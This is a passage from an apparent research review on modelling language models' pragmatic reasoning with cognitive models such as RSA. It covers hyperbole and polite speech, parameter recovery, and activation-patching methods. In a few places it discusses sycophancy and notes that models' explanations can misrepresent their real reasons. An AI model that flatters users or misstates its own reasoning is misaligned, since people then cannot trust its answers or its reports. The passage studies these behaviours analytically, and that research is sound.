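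The weights changed most in the first quarter of this training. UltraFeedback led to a higher informational weight than HH-RLHF, as the researchers had expected from its contents. The starting model mattered more than the dataset. Qwen kept a higher informational weight and a lower presentational weight than Llama, and training on the same answers did not make the two converge. The training method made little difference except to φ. With PPO, φ ended near 0.7 for all four combinations of model and dataset, while with DPO, Qwen's φ came close to 1.

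Qwen and Llama were both already "Instruct" models, which their developers had trained first on text and then to follow instructions. The lasting difference between them could have arisen at either stage. Two starting models are also too few to establish how much the starting point matters in general.

### A difference in priorities

The polite-speech model allows for differences in priorities, which the division into knowledge and reasoning leaves out. A language model in this task doesn't need to know anything about cakes, because the question states what the speaker thought. Two language models could also agree on what every answer means and how a listener would take it, and still choose differently because one gives more weight to the listener's feelings.

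Whether such a difference is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone preparing a cake for a competition may prefer a blunter answer than most people would give.

But fitting the model this way assumes, without testing, that the language model reasons soundly about the listener. The equations fix how the speaker predicts the listener's reaction, so an unusual choice can only affect the weights, α or the quality of the fit. Suppose a language model gives weight to seeming kind but doesn't predict that "terrible" will sound harsh. Its choices will resemble those of a speaker who doesn't care about seeming kind, and the fitted presentational weight may be low. To rule this out, researchers could ask the language model how a listener would interpret each answer and what the listener would think of the speaker, then put its responses into the equations, much as the full LM-RSA does with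 utterance likelihoods.

### Can the method find the right weights?

Different weights can also lead to nearly the same choices. In the small example with three answers, a speaker who puts 75% of the weight on the listener's feelings and 25% on information calls an awful cake "amazing" 87% of the time. A speaker who puts no weight on feelings, 60% on information and 40% on appearing to have a φ of 0.2 says "amazing" 92% of the time. The sycophancy pattern depends on the distinction between being kind, like the first speaker, and only wanting to look kind, like the second. Choices about better cakes, and more possible answers, may help tell the two apart.

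Parameter recovery measures whether they help enough. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Fit the cognitive model to real answers to get a set of parameters.
2. Use those parameters to simulate new answers.
3. Fit the cognitive model to the simulated answers.
4. Compare the new parameters with the ones that produced the simulation.

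If the values don't match, the method can't recover the weights even when the cognitive model is exactly right. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* points out that a fit can look realistic and still fail this test, and that some parameters may pass while others fail.

Murthy and colleagues do not report a parameter recovery analysis, and they acknowledge that S₂'s complexity may make its parameters hard to estimate reliably. The human results add to this concern because the estimate of φ depends heavily on which utilities the model includes. For people with both goals, φ was 0.36 with all three utilities, 0.17 without social utility, and 0.55 without informational utility, all fitted to the same data.

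A predictive check tests whether the fitted model produces realistic behavior. Murthy and colleagues ran one for the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They set aside a fifth of the answers, estimated the parameters from the rest and used them to predict the held-out fifth. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. If the error was averaged over the possible answers, a typical prediction was off by about 17 percentage points.

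The fitted values therefore carry some information, but outperforming random parameters is a weak test. A stronger test would compare the full model with a version that lacks presentational utility, as Yoon and colleagues did for people. The held-out answers also came from the same conditions as those used for fitting, so the check doesn't show whether the weights predict what a language model would say under a new goal or in a different kind of conversation.

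### Parameters that mean less in language models

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) shows how a fitted model can fail on language models even when it works for people. The study used two strategic games to examine mentalization, the use of other people's beliefs and intentions to guide one's own choices. In one game, an employee decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer, always played by a computer program, decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting the employer.

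The most sophisticated cognitive model had one parameter for how quickly players learn from the employer's moves and another for how much they consider the effect of their own moves on the employer's expectations. Among 67 people, both parameters were related to behavior as the researchers had predicted. For example, players with a higher second parameter switched more often between working and shirking, and earned more.

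In the language models, these relationships were weaker and only partly present. One reason is that repeated runs of a language model had almost the same fitted parameters and behaved almost identically, so there was little variation in one to relate to variation in the other. Sohail and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for every model except GPT-5, but GPT-5's runs also varied very little. They conclude that these relationships are interpretable only for people.

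This doesn't show that the parameters are meaningless in language models, since a lack of variation would hide even a real relationship. The predictive checks are more damaging. Sohail and colleagues chose the best-fitting cognitive model for each group and let it play the game. These are some of the results for language models without special prompting:

| Player | Rounds worked, real | Rounds worked, simulated | Switches, real | Switches, simulated |
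|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.6% | 35.2% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | 32.4% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |

DeepSeek almost always shirked, but the cognitive model that best explained its choices worked in two thirds of the rounds when simulated. That model was selected only because the alternatives were worse, and its parameters describe a player that behaves nothing like DeepSeek. When the researchers prompted language models to predict the employer's move before choosing, simulations from the fitted cognitive models came much closer to the language models' real behavior.

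In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, parameter recovery was good to excellent for each group's best-fitting model, which means the method could find the parameters of simulated players. That doesn't guarantee that the parameters explain much about real players. Players who adapted correctly to their opponent more often, according to one of these models, didn't score significantly higher, and this was true of people too.

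Identical runs are less of a problem for the polite-speech results, because Murthy and colleagues compared different models, instructions and stages of training. But similar answers could make their estimates look too precise. For each star rating, they entered a language model's answers as 104 choices, based on 13 scenes with ten combinations of names. If changing the names hardly matters, the number of independent observations is closer to 13 than to 104, and the real uncertainty could be nearly three times as large as it appears.

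The large shifts after an instruction to be informative or kind would probably remain after this correction. The distinction between caring about someone's feelings and wanting to look kind is much less certain, and it most needs a recovery test. The test needs no new answers from language models. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) includes one for a different task. The researchers simulated answers from each participant's fitted parameters, for both people and language models, and refitted the cognitive model 15 times.

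## How far can answers alone show where an error comes from?

Answers can show that a language model's interpretation of a remark doesn't follow from its own ratings of prices and speakers. They are weaker evidence of why this happens, because different combinations of beliefs and reasoning can produce the same interpretation.

Answers alone can't show whether an error comes from the prior or from the probability of the remark given that interpretation, because under Bayes' rule an interpretation depends only on the product of the two. Suppose one listener's prior for a 10,000-dollar kettle is ten times higher than another's, but this listener also thinks that buyers who paid that much are ten times less likely to say so. The products are the same, so both listeners give the same answer. A diagnosis of the error is therefore only as accurate as the separate measurements of the prior and the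 remark's probability.

### Does a model use the prices it states?

A language model might rate a 10,000-dollar kettle as nearly impossible when asked about kettles, yet treat it as quite possible when interpreting the buyer's remark. Its *stated* prior would then differ from its *operative* prior, the one it uses for interpretation. A model with accurate stated priors could have flat operative ones (all prices equally likely), which lead to the 76% literal reading in the small kettle example. Its reasoning would look faulty, even though it combined its operative prior with the remark correctly.

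A model's answer to a question can differ from the probabilities it assigns to text. For example, researchers can directly measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can ask the model which word is likely to come next. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these two methods in six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families, on tasks such as predicting a word and choosing the more grammatical sentence. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge.

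The number-word study, however, used prompted questions with the same scale to measure both priors and interpretations. A general difficulty with reporting probabilities should have distorted both, but the price priors were close to people's. The difficulty could still be greater for interpretation, since answering that question also requires reasoning about a remark.

Measuring a model's word probabilities directly wouldn't settle where an error comes from either. The probability it gives "10,000 dollars" after "The kettle cost" depends on what people write about kettles, including their jokes and complaints, so it doesn't reflect only what kettles cost. Many companies also don't give researchers full access to these probabilities.

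The scoring method can change results even when the questions stay the same. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods of scoring four models on irony, metaphor, indirect requests and four other kinds of language use. The researchers let the models write an answer, compared the probabilities of the answer texts, compared the probabilities of labels such as "A" and "B", asked for ratings on a five-point scale, and compared the models' numerical representations of the texts. For one GPT-3 model, three different methods gave the best results, depending on the kind of language. The researchers advise against ratings, which took more computation and brought no obvious benefit. The number-word study relied on ratings, though on a different scale. The choice of method seemed to matter less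 for the better models, so it may also matter less for newer ones.

A second remark can help separate a bad operative prior from a failure to consider the speaker's goals. Suppose the buyer says "It cost 500 dollars" instead. These are the probabilities that the small kettle example gives to a real price of 10,000 dollars:

| Listener | After "10,000" | After "500" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate priors, considers goals | 2% | 0.1% |
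| Flat operative priors, considers goals | 76% | 21% |
| Accurate priors, ignores goals | 100% | 0% |

The listener with flat priors suspects an understatement because buyers who only want to show annoyance sometimes say "500", and everyone who paid 10,000 dollars is annoyed. The exact figure depends on the example's assumptions, but a listener who ignores goals never suspects an understatement. The number-word study paired low statements with high prices, so researchers could run this check on existing answers.

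Researchers could also measure priors, likelihoods and posteriors (the probabilities after the evidence) all in the same way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calculates each in a separate run, from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. According to Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under another should multiply the odds between them by ten. The study correlates the changes the rule predicts with the actual changes. A high correlation would show that the updates follow the right pattern, but not that they are the right size.

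### Is the cognitive model right about people?

The diagnosis of faulty reasoning assumes that the RSA model combines beliefs roughly as people do. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have criticized Bayesian models of this kind since 2013. They argue that researchers can usually build several equally plausible models of a task and have no principled way to choose among them. Researchers may then choose whichever model happens to fit the data.

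One of their examples is the game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. With α = 1, the RSA listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square 60%. But suppose the listener expects speakers always to choose the most informative word. A speaker who meant the circle would then always say "circle", so "blue" must mean the square, with a probability of 100%. Marcus and Davis consider this version easier to justify in advance, but it fits people's bets much worse. They explain the calculations in *Supplement to "How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?"*

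Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied in *Relevant and Robust*, and Marcus and Davis responded in *Still searching for principles*. They accept one point from the reply, that RSA researchers have consistently assumed that speakers prefer the better option without always choosing it, rather than picking a new rule for each experiment. But they object that RSA models also assume, without justification, that the listener knows which words the speaker could have chosen. They give Kao and colleagues' number-word model as an example.

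This assumption can matter a great deal for hyperbole. In the small kettle example, an annoyed buyer can choose only among "50", "500" and "10,000". If we add one more extreme number, such as "a million", the probability that "10,000" is meant literally stays at about 2%. It rises to 12% with 20 added numbers and to 38% with 100, because exaggerating buyers spread their remarks over more numbers while a truthful buyer still has only one number to say. Real speakers can name any number, and nobody has measured how many alternatives a listener considers.

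Researchers also choose the communicative goals by hand. When Kao and colleagues removed goals from their model, it lost either hyperbole or the approximate reading of round numbers. That is good evidence that listeners consider something like these goals, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

Still, the objection that researchers choose a model after the fact applies less to the language-model results. Kao and colleagues published the goals and equations in 2014, and the later study changed only two fitted settings. The original model, with settings chosen to fit people's price ratings, also predicted their attitude ratings. Marcus and Davis also object to claims that people reason optimally. Goodman and colleagues replied that "an optimal analysis is not the optimal analysis". The diagnosis doesn't depend on this dispute, because it needs a model that describes people well, whether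 or not they reason optimally.

### A language model that doesn't match the RSA speaker

A mismatch with RSA is harder to interpret without human answers for comparison. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) tested Llama3-8B-Instruct as a speaker in 2,940 reference games, in which one player describes an object so that another can pick it out. Each game had seven pieces of furniture that differed in type, size, color and orientation. They prompted Llama to describe one piece in as few words as possible, then scored many possible descriptions by the probability Llama gave to the text and by the probability that an RSA speaker would use it.

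RSA needs a list of alternative descriptions and a way to decide whether each is true of an object. Jian and Siddharth tried two versions of each. One list contained descriptions that Llama generated, and the other contained every combination of features that fitted some object in the game. To judge truth, they used either a simple rule that checked the features or Llama's yes-or-no judgments.

| How RSA decided what was true | Correlation of scores | Correlation of rankings |
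|---|---|---|
| Rule that checks features | 0.303 | 0.736 |
| Llama's judgments | 0.291 | 0.606 |

Llama and RSA therefore agreed much better on the order of the descriptions than on their scores. But some of the agreement on order comes from combining the two lists, because Llama could distinguish its own descriptions from the constructed ones. Among its own descriptions, the ranking correlations ranged only from about −0.25 to 0.50. Llama also tended to favor literal descriptions over the more economical ones that RSA scores higher. Trying six values of α between 0.2 and 3 didn't change the overall pattern. Jian and Siddharth conclude that there isn't enough evidence to call Llama a pragmatic speaker.

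The study doesn't show that Llama speaks differently from people, because it had no human participants. People also mention features the listener doesn't need, as Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024) point out in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*. Someone might well say "the large red chair" when the room has only one chair. If so, RSA may be the model that departs from human speech here.

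Awkward wording could lower the correlations too. Constructed descriptions that left out the type of furniture used "thing" instead, as in "a green thing". Llama may give such phrases a low probability simply because they are unusual. The study also compares only the final scores, so it can't show whether Llama predicted the listener's reaction incorrectly or didn't account for the listener at all. Jian and Siddharth propose human experiments and tests of other models as next steps.

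### The same answers from different procedures

A good fit to RSA doesn't show that a person or a language model follows its steps. In the experiment that introduced RSA, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with people's bets. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, describe a later critique by Sikos and colleagues, who pointed out that only one in twelve of the game scenarios required the listener to compare the speaker's options. In the others, either the word fitted a single object or the listener's prior expectation about which object a speaker would mention determined the answer. When Sikos and colleagues collected new data with the same mix of scenarios, RSA didn't fit the data significantly better than a literal listener with the same priors.

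This is a good reason to compare every LM-RSA with a literal listener that has the same priors. But hyperbole is a harder test than most of those games, because a literal listener assigns zero probability to every nonliteral reading.

Even correct answers in a difficult game can come from something simpler than reasoning about the speaker. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) asked participants after the last round to explain how they had chosen. From their explanations and from changes to the pictures, Mayn found that visual features of the materials in several earlier studies had let people find the right object without pragmatic reasoning. A version with plain shapes and colors had less of this problem. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* also argues for asking participants about their strategies.

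People's reports of their own reasoning can change which cognitive model seems right. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), 72 people talked through their reasoning while choosing between risky options. A language model proposed cognitive models for each person, either from the choices alone or from the choices and the transcripts together. For 69.4% of participants, the best model found with the transcripts belonged to a different family from the best model found without them. The models found with the transcripts also predicted new choices better on average. Some of the changes in family may be due to chance, since the search depends on which models the language model proposes. Running the search twice on the choices alone would show how often the family changes without the transcripts.

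Language models can explain their answers too, but Hu and Levy cite evidence that these explanations can systematically misrepresent the real reasons. An explanation is therefore more useful for making predictions than as a record of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might write that it took the buyer literally because kettles can be expensive. If that is the real reason, telling it that kettles are cheap should change its answer.

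Two language models can also produce similar probabilities through different internal processing. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared small models on sentences with the last word missing. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M correlated at 0.92, but GPT-2's estimates for likely words changed sharply at the last step of processing, while Pythia's developed gradually.

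### What averages hide

Researchers usually compare RSA with the average of many people, who differ in how deeply they reason about speakers. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) had people play a game with robots and monsters that wore hats or scarves. A partner could send one picture as a clue, but had no picture for "robot" or "scarf". Suppose the clue is a red hat, and both a robot and a green monster are wearing one. The robot is the better guess, because the partner could have sent the green monster picture to indicate the monster but had only the hat picture to indicate the robot.

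A listener can work this out even if they assume that the partner picks a true clue at random. In harder rounds, both characters had a second possible clue, but only one of those clues would have identified its character uniquely. To solve these rounds, the listener has to expect the partner to prefer informative clues, as the pragmatic listener in RSA does.

Players chose the intended character in 77% of the easier rounds and 57% of the harder ones. A model with a mixture of listeners predicted these choices better than one in which everyone reasons like the RSA listener. Its estimated mixture was:

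| Type of listener | Share |
|---|---|
| Takes clues literally | 30% |
| Assumes that the partner picks any true clue | 56% |
| Expects informative clues, as in RSA | 14% |

A language model that solved the easier rounds and guessed on the harder ones would fit RSA poorly but would resemble the largest group of people. This mix of groups comes from one artificial game, so it is weak evidence of how many people recognize an exaggerated price. But because people differ, a diagnosis should compare a language model with individual people as well as with their average.

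These differences have several possible sources. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) links better performance to logical reasoning and theory of mind. Duff and colleagues suggest that people start with a simple strategy and try a more demanding one if that fails. If so, a literal answer in an early round doesn't show that someone can't reason more deeply.

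Averaging over test items can also hide errors. Franke and colleagues gave 302 people text versions of a reference game like the one with the blue square. The 100 items had the same logical structure but different colors, shapes, textures and orders. People's answers varied little enough between items that a single RSA prediction for all of them fitted well. GPT-3.5's predictions varied much more between items, sometimes favoring the wrong option, and the variation didn't match people's.

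One version of GPT-3.5's predictions, which counted only the model's top choice for each item, fitted people's average choices as both speakers and listeners, but not their choices on individual items. Franke and colleagues describe it as "right for the wrong reasons". Suppose people choose the intended object 70% of the time on every item, while a model always chooses it on 70 items and never on the other 30. The averages are identical, but the model doesn't match people on any item. Two other ways of averaging GPT-3.5's predictions failed to fit people's choices as listeners. None of six Llama 2 models fitted the individual items either.

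RSA's own fit to the averages is less impressive than it may seem. Franke and colleagues fitted two settings, α and a rate of random errors, separately for speakers and listeners. With these settings, RSA can produce nearly any split of choices in which the intended object is chosen most often and the object that doesn't fit the word is chosen least often. The researchers reduced this freedom by assuming in advance that extreme settings were unlikely.

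The fitted values of α also differed, at about 3.1 for speakers and 0.67 for listeners. If listeners had expected speakers to be as precise as the speakers really were, RSA predicts they would have chosen the intended object about 83% of the time instead of 56%, before accounting for random errors. So people didn't interpret words quite as RSA would predict from the way people speak.

The number-word study is less prone to this problem because it correlated ratings for separate combinations of statement and price, though for only three products.

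### A literal answer may fit the task as the model understood it

Mayn found that listeners may interpret the same ambiguous message literally or look for an implied meaning, depending on how competent and cooperative the speaker seems. They also adjust quickly to a particular speaker. A language model that takes a price literally may similarly be responding as it would to a careful speaker, or to a test that rewards answers based strictly on the text. The prompt does resemble a test, since it gives a short story and then asks for a probability.

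Researchers disagree about whether such a failure can hide an ability. Hu and Levy discuss Roni Katzir's view that a language model's behavior directly reflects its competence, so its errors are failures of competence. People can correct a slip with more time, but Katzir thinks extra time doesn't help a language model. Hu and Levy reply that a model may contain information that it fails to use when answering a question, and that examples or written reasoning can sometimes correct the error. The gains from the toaster example fit their view, although the example's nonliteral answer may have changed how the models interpreted the task rather than how they reasoned.

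Misunderstanding the task probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the models also differed from people in the annoyance experiment. There, the question gave the real price, so trusting the buyer's statement would not have helped.

Researchers could test this explanation by changing the speaker but keeping the remark the same. The buyer could be a friend who loves to exaggerate, or an employee filling in an expense claim. If the model's interpretation changed as much as people's did, the model could evidently make the inference, and its literal answers to the original question would reflect its default assumptions about the speaker. Researchers could also ask the model how most people would interpret the remark, and compare that prediction with its own interpretation.

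### Controls for a firmer diagnosis

Measuring each component in several ways would show whether the diagnosis depends on the rating scale. For the price prior, researchers could ask the model to rate prices, choose the more likely of two, or fill one in. They could also compare asking the questions in one conversation with asking them in separate ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes this comparison for forecasts of related events, testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent across separate conversations and then within a single chat. If a model's price ratings and interpretations fit together only within one chat, the mismatch between separate questions would come partly from inconsistency across conversations.

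The current comparison also uses only one account of good reasoning, RSA. A poor match shows that the model does something other than RSA, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. Researchers could run several other procedures on the same priors, such as a literal listener, a listener who assumes a normal price whenever the stated one is absurd, and RSA with a longer list of alternatives. The procedure that best predicted the model's direct answers would suggest more specifically what the model does wrong.

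New items could remove much of the uncertainty about which priors a listener actually uses. For example, researchers could describe an invented gadget in the prompt and say that nine out of ten cost about 50 dollars. They would then be setting the prior themselves and could change it. If they raised the usual price to 1,000 dollars, a listener who uses the information should take "It cost 1,000 dollars" much more literally. Invented products would also rule out answers that a model remembers from published experiments, and the same people could supply the human standard for each version.

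Finally, researchers should fix their predictions before they collect the answers. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues suggest preregistration (publishing the planned analysis in advance) because the choice of scoring method leaves so much room to pick a favorable result. Five ways of asking, two versions of the LM-RSA and the choice of whether to refit its settings already make 20 possible analyses. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Analyses of the same answers are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

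Duff and colleagues preregistered a test of their account of reference games. As predicted, people who kept searching longer for a solution did better, but some of the account's numerical predictions failed. Researchers could also preregister a number-word study, specifying which pattern of answers would be evidence against faulty reasoning as the source of the errors.

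## Can the parts of a cognitive model be found inside a language model?

No published study seems to have searched a language model's internal activity for parts of the RSA model, such as a price prior, a list of alternative remarks or a set of utterance likelihoods. But the tools for such a search exist, and researchers have used them on related things, including what the sender of a message wants from the reply.

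Looking inside a language model could help because its answers alone can't show whether the prior it uses to interpret a remark matches the prior it gives when asked.

### Reading a variable, then swapping it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word piece as a list of numbers, called activations. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per word or word piece.

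To find activations that carry a variable, researchers train a probe, a simple program that predicts the variable from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe could also supply some of the knowledge itself. If it learns to associate the word "kettle" with low prices, it will predict kettle prices well whether or not the model represents them.

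Researchers test whether the model uses the information by replacing the activations with those from another input and checking whether the answer changes. Ku and colleagues place this method, called activation patching, at the lowest of Marr's levels. In an interchange intervention, researchers also use an explicit procedure, such as a cognitive model, to predict the new answer. If the predictions hold for every swap, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the procedure's variables correspond to parts of the network and affect the answer in the same way.

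Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Interpretability at Scale*. They told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if an amount of money lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca could do this by checking each limit separately. An amount of $9.50 passes the lower check but fails the upper one, so the answer is "no". If Alpaca works this way, replacing the result of the upper check with the result from a prompt where the amount is below the upper limit should change the answer to "yes".

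The researchers compared four procedures that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers couldn't distinguish them. They instead scored each procedure by how often its prediction matched Alpaca's answer after a swap. The two procedures that check limits separately scored at least as high as Alpaca's ordinary accuracy of 85%. The other two, which used the midpoint of the range or treated the range as a single unit, reached at most about 72%, compared with about 60% for randomly chosen combinations of activations. The task doesn't require inference about a speaker, but the same method could compare RSA with rival accounts of how a model interprets prices.

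### Giving a kettle the prices of a camera

The following experiment is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has run it. It would have four steps:

1. Choose an open model that rates kettle prices well but takes exaggerations too literally. The models in the number-word study won't do, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the activations.
2. Train a probe to read an item's usual prices from the activations just before the model interprets the buyer's remark. Test it on items that it hasn't seen.
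3. Replace the activations that carry the kettle's price prior with those from a prompt about a camera. Leave everything else unchanged, including the remark.
4. Compare the new interpretation with the one that RSA predicts.

Suppose that cameras cost 50, 500 or 10,000 dollars equally often, while kettles have the priors from the small example. The table shows the probability that RSA gives to the literal reading of two remarks about the kettle:

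| Swapped into the kettle prompt | "It cost 10,000 dollars" | "It cost 50 dollars" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 99% |
| Price prior of a camera | 76% | 87% |
| Price prior of a toaster that costs the same as a kettle | 2% | 99% |
| Goal of a buyer who wants only to report the exact price | 100% | 100% |

The second remark is a check on whether the swap only made the model more literal. That would make the literal reading of both remarks more likely, whereas the camera's prior should make it more likely for one and less likely for the other. The toaster is a control for whether disturbing the activations is enough to change the answer.

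The goal swap would help to rule out a shortcut, which is to assume a normal price whenever the stated one is absurd. A listener using this shortcut still needs to know what kettles cost, so swapping in the camera's prior could change its answer. But it doesn't consider the buyer's goal, so swapping the goal should have no effect.

A price prior is harder to find than the result of a yes-or-no check because it assigns a probability to every price. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) report somewhat encouraging results in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama-2-7B sequences of numbers to continue and trained probes to predict the average and spread of its possible answers before it wrote a digit. The probes identified the order of magnitude more than 90% of the time and estimated the spread well.

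These were time series rather than prices, and the probes covered only the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. So a similar probe for kettle prices could miss the very small probability that hyperbole depends on.

Reading the prior would be useful even without swapping it. Researchers could enter it into the RSA equations, much as the flight study did with beliefs about travelers. The resulting LM-RSA would be based on what the model represents during interpretation instead of on its answers to questions.

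### The closest studies to RSA

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied something close to a speaker's goal, namely whether someone sharing a thing they made wants recognition or criticism. A sentence early in each message indicates which one the sender wants, and the message ends with a sentence such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse." The ending is the same in both cases, so a probe that reads the activations there can't rely on the final words to tell them apart.

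Kwon's probe distinguished the two intentions almost perfectly in six open models, even with wordings that weren't in its training data, while a program that only compared words performed at chance. When the context only implied the intention, for example by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, the probe was right 87–95% of the time and the word-based program was right 65% of the time.

But Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition only 65% of the time, and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Kwon then shifted its activations in a direction associated with wanting recognition, which raised the figure to 98%. Three of the six models had a clear gap of this kind, while the other three usually respected the wish already.

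The shift wasn't very selective. In two Qwen models, it also reduced feedback for people who had explicitly asked for criticism, from 77% to 7% of replies in one and from 80% to 12% in the other. It therefore imposed one intention instead of making the models more sensitive to both. However, Kwon found that the direction was nearly unrelated to a direction for giving feedback, so it probably doesn't only control feedback. With a different pair of intentions, wanting support or wanting a solution, random shifts changed the replies about as much as the learned one.

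The goal in Kwon's study also differs from the one in the number-word model, because it concerns what the sender wants the reader to do rather than which part of a meaning the speaker wants to convey. Kwon's study also includes no numerical predictions like those from RSA.

*Assertion and Belief* (2026) does use RSA, but it bases the analysis on models' answers as speakers and listeners. It studies sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it". The 12 models usually identified these sentences as odd, but their judgments didn't come from a listener's reasoning about the speaker. The paper treats even the models' written reasoning as behavior, because it may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

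### Information that a model has but doesn't use

When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 14 models on 100 scenarios with an unstated requirement like this. The paper also included versions without the requirement and versions that stated it.

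A probe could tell the original scenarios from those without the requirement with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B, both open models. The researchers then replaced activations in the original scenarios with activations from versions that stated the requirement. This typically multiplied Qwen's odds of giving the right answer over the tempting one by about 590, but changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS. In Qwen, the replacement had only a small effect on scenarios that lacked the requirement.

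The evidence does not fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models know the requirement but don't use it. The probe separated original texts from edited ones, so it may have relied partly on their wording. The activations that helped Qwen came from a prompt that stated the requirement, so they show that Qwen can use the requirement when given it, not that it already knew it. The swap in GPT-OSS may have failed because it targeted the wrong place. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, they replaced activations at only one layer, and changing several might have worked.

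Their scenarios without the requirement are also a useful control when testing only a model's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 89% of the time when the requirement applied but only 60% when it didn't, which suggests that some of its correct answers came from a general preference for the cautious option. Prompts that told ten models to think first or list preconditions raised accuracy on the original scenarios by an average of at most four points, but widened the gap between the two versions by more than 40 points. A model might also seem to understand hyperbole because it treats every high price as an exaggeration, which remarks about items that really do cost 10,000 dollars would reveal.

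### Do pragmatics and theory of mind share machinery?

A listener who infers a buyer's goal is reasoning about another mind, so a language model might use the same internal mechanisms for pragmatics and theory of mind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) first compared the accuracy of 48 open models on both kinds of task. Models that did better on one also tended to do better on the other (correlation 0.68).

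The researchers looked for shared mechanisms using a method from brain imaging. They compared activations for stories that require reasoning about a mind with activations for similar stories that don't. In one story, for example, Tom doesn't know that someone has moved his keys. In the comparison story, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a false belief. Other sets of stories involved communication, economic games and moral intentions.

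In 20 models, they selected the units (individual activations in a layer's output) that differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units. They set these units to zero and retested the models. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of the units that differed least.

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale of the statistical model. These drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from switching off control units, which hadn't responded specifically to minds. The differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but the control units still produced drops roughly three quarters as large.

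It's also unclear whether the selected units are specific to social reasoning. Switching them off didn't clearly reduce accuracy on general language tasks, but the drop in pragmatics wasn't clearly larger than the drop on those tasks. Switching off some of the units also reduced the ability to track objects in a story. The units found with stories about irony and deceit should have been especially relevant to pragmatics, but switching them off didn't do clearly more damage than the control, a result the researchers call puzzling. They describe their evidence for shared machinery as suggestive, which seems right. Stronger evidence of sharing still wouldn't show that these units represent a speaker's goals or combine them with a prior.

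Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) map a wider range of abilities in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They extract recurring patterns from a model's activations and group them by the tasks that activate them, which gave 270 groups in the small model Gemma2-2B. Suppressing the groups most closely linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups. The map also improved predictions of people's brain activity as they processed language. The paper analyzes failures of four kinds (hallucination, bias, sycophancy and failure to refuse requests), so it is not evidence about how models interpret exaggerations, but the map might suggest where to look for a price prior.

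### A match can be too easy to find

Information in a network is often spread over many activations, so researchers need a rule to translate them into a procedure's variables. Usually a computer searches for the rule that makes the procedure's predictions fit best. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this rule can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any procedure.

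The problem also appears in untrained language models with random settings. With a flexible enough rule, the models' answers after swaps matched the predictions of a procedure for a simple language task 100% of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task. An equally flexible search could seem to find RSA in a model that doesn't interpret anything.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple linear rules. This restriction makes a match more informative, but it could miss a prior that the language model stores in a more complex form. Researchers looking for RSA should therefore fix the type of rule in advance, test the rule on new items and repeat the search on an untrained network.

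### What the results would mean

The camera swap could have several outcomes for a model that takes "10,000 dollars" too literally:

| Price prior during interpretation | Effect of the swap | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | The model has the prior but doesn't use it, which supports the diagnosis of faulty reasoning |
| Accurate | Changes the answer as RSA predicts | The model uses the prior, and the error comes from its treatment of goals or speakers |
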